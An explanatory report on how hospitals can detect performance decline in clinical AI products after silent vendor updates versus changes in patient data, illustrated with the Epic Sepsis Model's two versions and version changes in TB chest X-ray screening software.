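# Detecting silent performance degradation of clinical AI after vendor model updates

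## What can change in a clinical AI product after a hospital installs it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help care for patients. Some products estimate the risk of an illness such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others read X-rays and scans, and newer ones draft medical notes from recordings of visits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems decline and how to correct them. That count excludes products whose makers do not present them as medical devices.

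The product a hospital carefully tested may differ from the one its clinicians use a year later, because the vendor or one of its suppliers has changed part of it. Performance can also fall while the software stays the same, because the patients, equipment or record-keeping have changed. The two problems look much the same on the ward, but their remedies differ. A hospital would take up a bad update with the vendor, while a change in patients may call for a new alert setting or a retrained model.

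### From model provider to hospital

A clinical product built on a language model usually involves three parties. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or screening program that uses the product on patients. The vendor sells the product. The model provider trains and hosts the underlying foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products use.

Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's note-writing tool, has many parts. According to Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper*, speech recognition turns the conversation between clinician and patient into text, and a language model drafts the note, which the clinician must review before it enters the record. Software checks each prompt for flagged words, scores it for harmful content and compares it with a "dynamic blocklist" to which Microsoft can add phrases. An allow list lets through clinical terms that would otherwise be flagged. Another component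 rejects requests outside the tool's accepted uses, and the guardrail checks run again on the model's answer. Microsoft tests new models against the existing ones before putting them into production. It also states that the product is not a medical device.

Microsoft is both the vendor and the host here, since the product uses Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Abridge (2026), which also sells a note-writing tool, announced that it was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA on its own foundation model for clinical conversations. Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) note in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* that a vendor may own all, some or none of the speech and language technology in its product. (Two of the five authors work at Suki, a vendor of such tools.) A vendor that owns none may have little say over an update. FDA said in an August 2026 discussion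 paper, as reported by Applied Clinical Trials (2026), that the model's developer may start a change that the device manufacturer did not ask for.

### What can change, and what a hospital can see

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers. The model layer covers the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and their compression. The system layer covers what surrounds the model, such as prompts, filters and routing. The surface layer covers differences between the ways of reaching a model, such as a chatbot or a programming interface (API). The table follows the same order, from the model outward, and adds two parts that matter in clinical products, the threshold and the screen the clinician works on.

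| Part | What it does | What a hospital sees when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds; further training alters them | Only different outputs |
| Compression | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run | Only different outputs, unless the host publishes the precision |
| Serving software | Runs the model on the host's machines | Only different outputs, some of them malformed |
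| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of every request | Only different outputs |
| Retrieval | Selects the records or references that the model receives | Sometimes a different list of sources |
| Safety filters | Block requests or answers | Refusals or missing text |
| Routing | Decides which of several models answers | Only different outputs |
| Threshold | Sets the score above which the product raises an alert or calls a case positive | The new value, if the hospital controls it; otherwise more or fewer alerts |
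| Interface | Presents the output for review and editing | The change itself |

Clinicians can most easily observe the parts of the product they use directly, but most of what shapes the output lies behind those parts. Hospitals get release notes, but these are most informative about features. In the notes for version 3.3.0 of Dragon Copilot, Microsoft marked most items as requiring no action. It had introduced new models for emergency and urgent care the quarter before, and it now warned that an older formatting option might make their assessment-and-plan section worse than what they produced without it. Microsoft was removing the option for that reason. A clinician who had left the option on may have spent the intervening weeks with a poorer section than the product could produce, though not necessarily a poorer one than before the new models.

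Changes to the hidden parts can seriously degrade a product's output even when the model stays the same. The clearest documented cases come from outside medicine. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic rolled out new serving software that degraded some answers from its model Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, while the model's name stayed the same, as Willison recorded in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on how quickly audits of hosted models go out of date, gives changes in how OpenAI serves an unchanged model as one way GPT-4.1 could have shifted between two rounds of testing.

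A vendor can also change how a product behaves by editing its prompts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced a month of complaints to three changes in the products built around its models, including the programming tool Claude Code. The API was unaffected. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), reports that one line added to the system prompt lowered an evaluation score by 3%. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so users reported different symptoms (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). The complaints resulted from the supplier's updates rather than from any change in the users. None of these updates was shown to harm a patient, but a clinical product that runs on hosted models has the same kinds of parts.

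*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-4 to summarize inpatient stays at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The default content filter classed some of the clinical language as violent and blocked the requests until the team installed a custom configuration. This was a set-up fault, not the result of an update, but it suggests that if a host later tightened a safety filter, some summaries could go missing even though the model and the notes were the same.

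Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system's behavior without a disclosure that ties the change to a named version and a date. This includes undisclosed changes to a filter or to routing, even if the model's weights stay the same. Their definition depends on what the public can trace, but a hospital may be able to trace less. A model provider may publish a dated notice that doesn't help the hospital, because the hospital does not know which model its vendor uses. Many silent updates presumably improve the product.

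Data drift is a change in the patients, equipment or records behind a model's inputs, while the model stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines and devices regulator, and describes several forms of drift. The inputs can change, as when a speech-based tool from one region is used on speakers with a wider range of accents. The illness can become more or less common. The relationship between the inputs and the illness can also change, because doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria or a hospital moves to a new coding system. The group also counts a manufacturer's change of threshold as drift, but this report treats it as an update because the manufacturer has altered the product.

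### Measuring performance

Whether a change matters depends on what the hospital measures, because the same change affects the usual measures quite differently. In a hypothetical example, a product scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, and raises an alert when a patient's score passes the threshold.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
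| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the product flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of well patients that it doesn't flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

If sepsis becomes twice as common and the product doesn't change, 200 patients are ill. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the product flags 160 ill and 80 well patients, and the positive predictive value rises to 67%. A hospital that tracked only this number would record an improvement caused entirely by the change in its patients. If sepsis instead stays at 10% and the vendor lowers the threshold, the product might flag 90 ill and 180 well patients. Sensitivity then rises to 90%, specificity drops to 80%, and only a third of alerts are correct.

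The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random ill patient above a random well one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on any alert threshold. If an update halved every score, the AUROC would not change, but an alert threshold left at its old value would miss many ill patients.

Halving the scores would also ruin calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 0.8, about 80% go on to have the event. Calibration can also worsen without an update, even if ranking doesn't. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which ranking held steady while calibration worsened because of data drift (changes in how often the illness occurred and in what the predictors meant).

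Note-writing tools have no threshold and no single right answer, so hospitals measure them by counting errors, which include words the speech recognition got wrong, findings the note left out, and statements in the note that nobody made. The problem of attribution is the same whichever measure a hospital picks.

### Separating the update from the patients

Write M(f, P) for the performance of model f on patients P, where f covers the whole product, filters and prompts included. Let f0 and P0 be the old version and the patients it served, and f1 and P1 the present version and today's patients. The hospital observes M(f1, P1) − M(f0, P0). Adding and subtracting M(f0, P1), the performance the old version would have had on today's patients, splits that change in two:

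M(f1, P1) − M(f0, P0) = {M(f1, P1) − M(f0, P1)} + {M(f0, P1) − M(f0, P0)}

The first pair of braces holds the effect of the update, and the second holds the effect of the change in patients. Suppose sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. If the old version would have reached 78% on today's patients, the update lowered sensitivity by eight points and the change in patients lowered it by two. If the old version would also have reached only 70%, the update had no effect on sensitivity. If it would have reached 85%, the update lowered sensitivity by fifteen points, but easier cases offset five of them. A harmful update can therefore leave measured sensitivity unchanged if easier cases offset its whole effect.

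The key quantity is M(f0, P1), which can be measured only by running the old version on today's patients. The hospital can't do this after a silent update because it had no reason to save the old version and, if the product is hosted, never had a copy.

The hospital can prepare a substitute in advance by running a fixed set of cases, F, through the product and saving the outputs together with the answers its clinicians consider right. Later it runs the same cases again. Because the patients are identical both times, the difference M(f1, F) − M(f0, F) cannot come from data drift. Some vendors provide tools for this. For the nursing version of Dragon Copilot, Microsoft offers a tool that lets administrators build test cases from transcripts and see where expected observations are missing from the output.

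The substitute measures the update's effect on past patients, but the formula requires its effect on current patients. The two agree only if the update affects both groups equally. If a new speech model does worse with an accent that was rare when the hospital chose its cases, the frozen set will show no decline while notes get worse for a growing group of patients. Adding new cases helps, but the hospital must save an output for each one from the version then in use, so a new case has no baseline from before the day it was added.

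Small test samples also make changes hard to detect. In the London study, physicians declined to sign one of nine summaries in the final test, and the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 2% to 43%. A sample of nine would reveal little besides a collapse in performance. Language models also vary from run to run. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. To tell how much of that came from an update, one would need to know how often GPT-4 changes its answers within a single afternoon. A later section covers formal tests for hosted models that account for this variation.

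Where and when the test cases are run also matters. Sending a frozen set straight to the model's API would have missed the Claude Code changes of April 2026, which affected only the products built on top of the model. A monthly run could easily have missed the 56.5 hours in August 2025. All this testing takes staff and money. Biro and colleagues recommend repeatable local testing but concede that most US health care organizations may lack the resources for it and will have to rely on results from vendors and academic centers.

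The formula also treats patients as independent of the model, a simplification that no test set can correct, because a product that works changes its patients. Rotalinti and colleagues use the example of sepsis prediction, where early treatment prompted by alerts can alter patients' physiology, the tests clinicians order, and the link between the recorded data and the outcome. They regard working out how much each cause contributed to a decline as an open problem, even when each cause is known.

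### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To compute M on live patients, a hospital must know which of them were actually ill. For a model that predicts diabetes within five years, the hospital must wait five years to find out. In screening, a positive result leads to further tests, which show fairly soon whether it was right. But a patient whom the product wrongly clears goes home, and the missed disease, often the more dangerous kind of error, may be discovered much later or at another hospital.

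Treatment permanently obscures other outcomes. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may show a false alarm even though the alert helped. A draft note should be checked against what the patient and clinician said, but few people will replay the recording. The clinician's review is supposed to catch errors, but Biro and colleagues point out that clinicians tend to trust automated output and lack the time and training to fact-check it.

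Guan and colleagues distinguish monitoring with true outcomes from monitoring without them. In the first, an alarm goes off when a measure such as the AUROC falls more than a set amount below its value at validation. In the second, the hospital compares the spread of the product's recent outputs with that of an earlier period, which it can do the same day. But this comparison gives less information, as the invented sepsis counts show. Flagged patients rose from 170 to 240 per 1,000 when the illness became twice as common with no change to the product, and to 270 when the vendor instead lowered the threshold. The hospital could not tell from the count alone which of the two had happened. An update could also make the product flag 60 ill and 110 well patients, which would lower sensitivity from 80% to 60% while the total stayed at 170.

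That leaves user complaints, which are slow to reveal a problem even under good conditions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that people began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025. At first, the company could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent, and then found three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic had access to every part of its own system. A hospital would have fewer complaints to work from and would also have to consider whether its patients had changed.

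## The Epic Sepsis Model: performance drift and a new version

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of US hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' electronic health record software. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Published evaluations attribute its performance problems to weaknesses present from the start and to data drift. None documents a silent update. Epic announced the new version that replaced the model in 2022, and hospitals chose when to adopt it.

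### How the score becomes an alert

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's data into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations. The inputs come from the health record and include antibiotics, a choice that later proved important. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and raises an alert the first time the score reaches the hospital's threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and that a committee at the University of Michigan chose 6.

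Hospitals had reason to turn on the Epic Sepsis Model because it came with record software they already owned and federal agencies judge them partly on sepsis. Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but hospitals had little independent evidence that the model worked, since it was proprietary and few outsiders had tested it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients.

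### The Michigan validation

The first widely noticed test came from the University of Michigan's health system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

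At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what clinicians already noticed, since it flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all those with sepsis.

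Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many potential cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model. It also pointed to the 183 patients, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The tuning argument is a partly valid objection to the alert counts, although the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and a higher one would have missed even more septic patients. The argument doesn't apply to the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

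The low AUROC looks like a weakness the model had from the start, because the scores date from soon after its release, when there had been little time for drift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic developed the model. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Michigan's patients may also have differed from those at the three organizations where Epic built the model, and that difference would have existed from the first day of use.

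### The pandemic and the switch-off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused its Epic Sepsis Model alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked whether the number of alerts had risen in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, aligned them to the first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day at a threshold of 6.

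| Week beginning, relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the drop in patients would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. The number of alerts also rose by 43%, so staff had more alerts to handle despite having fewer patients.

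Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the switch-off to data drift. They call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision. Data drift is by far the most likely cause, because the share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied among the smaller ones. An update sent to every hospital would presumably have had a more uniform effect.

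It is less clear whether the model became less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite a large difference in alerts. If so, the model's ranking did not get worse, and alerts increased because sicker patients more often scored above an unchanged threshold. A hospital might have fixed that by raising the threshold. Michigan eventually resumed the model's alerts before moving to version 2 in November 2024.

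In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues also describe a cause that is hard to classify because neither the model nor the patients have changed. A routine update to a health record system can change how the system defines a variable, and a model that depends on that variable then makes wrong predictions. At a hospital that uses Epic's model, Epic both updates the record system and supplies the model. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to review how each variable maps to the model before a new record system goes live, and to monitor the model's inputs and outputs for statistical changes afterwards.

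### Ten years of data in the STAT and MIT experiment

A change in record-keeping was also central to an experiment by the news site STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) tested how the performance of sepsis models would change over time if the models were not updated. They did not have Epic's model, so they built imitations from the kinds of data it uses, including diagnoses, laboratory results and medication orders. They built others from the inputs to Dascena's rival product, which are six vital signs and the patient's age.

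The data came from about 50,000 intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The researchers trained each model on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on later ones. They used two designs, a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's data hour by hour. Because the models were not updated after training, any decline in performance had to come from data drift.

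| Model (AUROC) | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
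| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs eventually performed close to chance. In October 2015 the hospital had switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard set of diagnosis codes. The models were trained only on the old codes and could not interpret the new ones. When the researchers retrained the neural network without the codes, its performance fell by 0.045 over the decade, compared with 0.204 before.

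Yang and colleagues conclude that the new codes were a major cause of the decline. That holds for the neural network, but Epic's version 1 was a logistic regression, and the logistic regression lost 0.08 both with and without the codes. Something else must explain its decline, possibly a change in testing. The hospital took fewer samples for microbiology in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. These changes are connected because the study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction together with suspected infection. In a hospital's records, suspected infection means that someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A hospital that takes cultures later will therefore record later sepsis, even if its patients fall ill at the same time as before.

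The experiment shows how much a frozen model's performance can decline, but it provides little evidence of how much Epic's did. The researchers state that their results do not directly reflect the commercial products, and they did not account for retraining a hospital might do in the meantime.

### Predictions made after treatment had begun

Doctors often start treating sepsis before the patient formally meets the definition. At Michigan, they had ordered a relevant test or treatment before that point in 85% of septic hospitalizations. Doctors learn nothing new from an alert that arrives after such an order, but most evaluations count it as a success. A model that uses antibiotic orders as an input can score well in these evaluations because the orders already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

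Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered for version 1. They took 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and assigned each one the highest score it had reached by a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
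| Also before any order for a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than chance. Some of the drop occurred because prediction is harder early in a stay, when the record holds less information. To estimate how much, the researchers built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third rows, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data therefore explains a good part of the decline, and the model's reliance on clinicians' behavior probably explains much of the rest. That reliance came from the choice of inputs, so the weakness was present from the start.

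Becker's Hospital Review reported on another study that found the alerts came long after clinicians had recognized possible sepsis. Epic responded that its model had been the most accurate of the scoring systems in that study, which may well be true but doesn't address the late alerts.

Some evidence suggests that version 1 helped patients anyway. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, describes a study from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, that found the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began, though they consider it prone to bias. That study identified septic patients from billing codes, and the added attention to sepsis may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a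 study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A model with a poor AUROC may still help if it prompts busy staff to act sooner on a suspicion they already have.

### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared. Epic told Becker's that it released the model in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*), but Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, which it said did not exist when it developed the first model.

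The biggest change let each hospital train the model on its own patients. Documents that STAT obtained for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic recommended doing so before clinical use. For example, at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, Epic fixed the model's design, inputs and training settings in advance. Staff matched each input to the corresponding item in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from the first five months of 2023.

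"Version 2" therefore refers to a training procedure, and two hospitals that both use it have different models, so results published by one are less informative for others. Retraining is also an update that the hospital carries out itself, on a date it knows.

From March to August 2024, Mass General Brigham ran the new version on every adult patient without showing clinicians the scores. Few hospitals had done such a shadow run with version 1. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition used in training. It was 0.94 for the definition used in federal quality reporting and 0.85 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. The choice of definition alone therefore changed the AUROC by as much as 0.09. A hospital that changed its definition between two audits could mistake that difference for an improvement or a decline in the model.

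Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each week and found no drift, although up to 15 months had passed since the end of the training data. The model did not change during the study. These results are reassuring, but they cover less than half a year and no event like the pandemic.

False alarms remained common. At a threshold of 9, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. Only 11% of the flagged patients later developed sepsis.

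Version 2 seems to depend less on treatment already under way. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first blood culture or, separately, before the first intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75, still far better than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion, which reports no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition.

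### Both versions on the same patients

The largest test of version 2 so far compares it with version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Each system had trained version 2 on its own data and used it for live alerts, while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. Because both versions scored the same patients, the comparison isolates the effect of the update, which is the first term in the formula that separates the effects of updates from those of changes in patients.

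Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When each version detected 60% of septic patients, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for version 2 and 7% to 14% for version 1. An earlier study in MetroHealth's emergency department, summarized by Dutta and colleagues, found an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1.

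Some of version 2's advantage may come from the design of the test. The outcome was Sepsis-3, which only version 2 had been trained to predict. Clinicians saw only version 2's alerts and might have responded by ordering the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results, but found that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites. Because every site had trained version 2 locally, the study can't separate the effect of local training from that of the new design.

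| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row shows a gap in coverage that the AUROC does not reflect. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. The study therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up nearly a third of all septic patients.

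The thresholds also differ widely between sites and from those of version 1. Michigan had used a threshold of 6 with the old model but would have needed 14 to catch 60% of cases with the new one. A hospital that changed versions but kept its old threshold would probably have received many more alerts, even though the new model ranked patients better.

Epic cited this study in response to a 2026 meta-analysis that found its prediction tools varied widely between sites. The company told TechTarget that most of the studies in the meta-analysis covered its first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital. This is a fair reply for hospitals that have switched to version 2. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 for live predictions, but more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

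### What a hospital could have measured, and when

A hospital could have discovered version 1's weakness in a shadow run, before any alerts reached nurses. Michigan had about eight septic hospitalizations a day, so it would have had 100 cases in roughly two weeks. With 100 cases and an AUROC of 0.63, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.06, small enough to rule out 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. The hospital would first have had to define sepsis, then wait for the patients' records to be complete. It could also have used the same data to check the timing of alerts, because the health record stores the time of every order.

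In the spring of 2020, the daily share of patients with an alert was the useful figure to track. In a hospital with 500 patients and a usual share of 9%, chance alone would produce about 33 to 57 alerts on most days. The 24 hospitals averaged 11% in the second week of the pandemic, which would mean 55 alerts, still within that range. Their 15% average in the third week would mean 75 alerts, well above it. Hospitals can make this kind of check routine with control charts, which mark the limits of normal variation. At Michigan, such a check might have led staff to question the alerts about a week before the hospital paused them.

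The count would not have shown whether Epic had changed the model. The hospital could have checked this by entering a few invented patients into a test copy of its record system in January and again in April. Version 1 is a fixed formula, so the same patient should always receive the same score, and even one different score would have suggested a change in the software. The test patients would have to be entered through the record system, as real ones are, so that the test also covered any update that had redefined an input. Hospitals did not need to detect the 2015 switch to new diagnosis codes, because they knew the date in advance and before then could have tested any model that used the codes.

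When a hospital switches to version 2, it could keep the old version running in the background, as the four health systems did for two to seventeen months. Even after the hospital has chosen a version, comparing the two sets of scores can help explain a later decline. If both versions decline together, the likely cause is a change in the patients or in the records that both models use. If only the new version declines, the hospital has reason to check what has changed in it since the switch, starting with any retraining the hospital did itself.

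## Tuberculosis X-ray software: what a version update does to a fixed threshold

Many tuberculosis (TB) screening programs use software to read chest X-rays, and studies of this software provide the clearest published evidence of how a vendor's update changes a clinical product. Several research groups have run old and new versions on the same X-rays, so data drift can't explain the differences between versions. The vendors gave each release a version number, so anyone who checked it could see that the software had been updated, but users did not learn how the scoring had changed.

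### From an X-ray score to a laboratory test

In national surveys in Africa and Asia, 40% to 79% of people with infectious TB reported none of the classic symptoms, as Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. Screening programs therefore X-ray people who may feel well, often in places with few radiologists. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. Its review covered three products: CAD4TB from Delft Imaging in the Netherlands, qXR from Qure.ai in India, and INSIGHT CXR from Lunit in South Korea.

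Each product uses a neural network to give an X-ray an abnormality score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the software found more that looks like TB. The score is not a probability, and a 60 from one product is not equivalent to a 60 from another. People who score above the screening program's threshold give a sputum sample for a confirmatory test, usually Xpert, which detects the DNA of the TB bacterium. People who score below it usually go home without this test.

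The threshold determines both how many cases a screening program misses and how many tests it pays for. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites a project in the Philippines which estimated that raising its qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would increase the share of tests saved from 25% to 42% and the share of cases missed from 4% to 10%. Many products come without a recommended threshold, according to WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021), a toolkit that helps programs choose their own. WHO's target for a test of this kind is at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

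### Two products in Dhaka

*Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions each of CAD4TB and qXR on 12,890 X-rays from three screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Staff at the centers had asked everyone for sputum, whatever the X-ray showed, and the Xpert test had found TB in 4,308 people. The vendors had no access to the images.

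| Version | AUROC | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold | Xpert tests saved per 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB 6 | 0.823 | 62 | 61.4% | 10,300 |
| CAD4TB 7 | 0.903 | 50 | 72.8% | 12,200 |
| qXR 2 | 0.872 | 61 | 66.8% | 11,200 |
| qXR 3 | 0.906 | 60 | 74.2% | 12,400 |

The last column compares each version with testing everyone. It is calculated from the sensitivity and specificity, assuming that 19% of the people screened have TB, as Qin and colleagues did in their model. Both updates improved the software, and only the newer versions met WHO's target.

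A program using qXR could have installed version 3 and kept its existing threshold, because the score needed for 90% sensitivity barely changed. At a threshold of 50, sensitivity was 93.0% with the old version and 92.5% with version 3, while the share of tests saved rose from 50.9% to 57.8%.

CAD4TB's scores changed much more. The median score fell from 53 to about 10 for people without TB and rose from 81 to 97 for people with TB. If a program had kept a threshold of 60, its sensitivity would have dropped from 92% to 88%. In a group of 20,000 people, 3,800 of whom had TB, it would have missed about 460 cases instead of 300. It would also have run fewer tests. Some programs might accept that trade-off, but in this case it would have happened without anyone deciding to make it.

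### Three versions in KwaZulu-Natal

Updates to the same product worsened results more at a fixed threshold in rural South Africa. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran versions 5, 6 and 7 on X-rays from 9,912 residents of a district in KwaZulu-Natal, 99 of whom had confirmed TB. The table shows how each version would have performed at a threshold of 40.

| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
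|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 79.8% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Specificity | 57.4% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Share of all residents sent for a test | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| TB cases missed, of 99 | 20 | 11 | 33 |

The three AUROCs are statistically indistinguishable, but a program that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold would have missed three times as many TB cases. The 22 additional people missed would have gone home with a normal result and had no reason to complain. The program's laboratory would have received less than a quarter as many samples, which a manager could easily take for a benefit of the new software.

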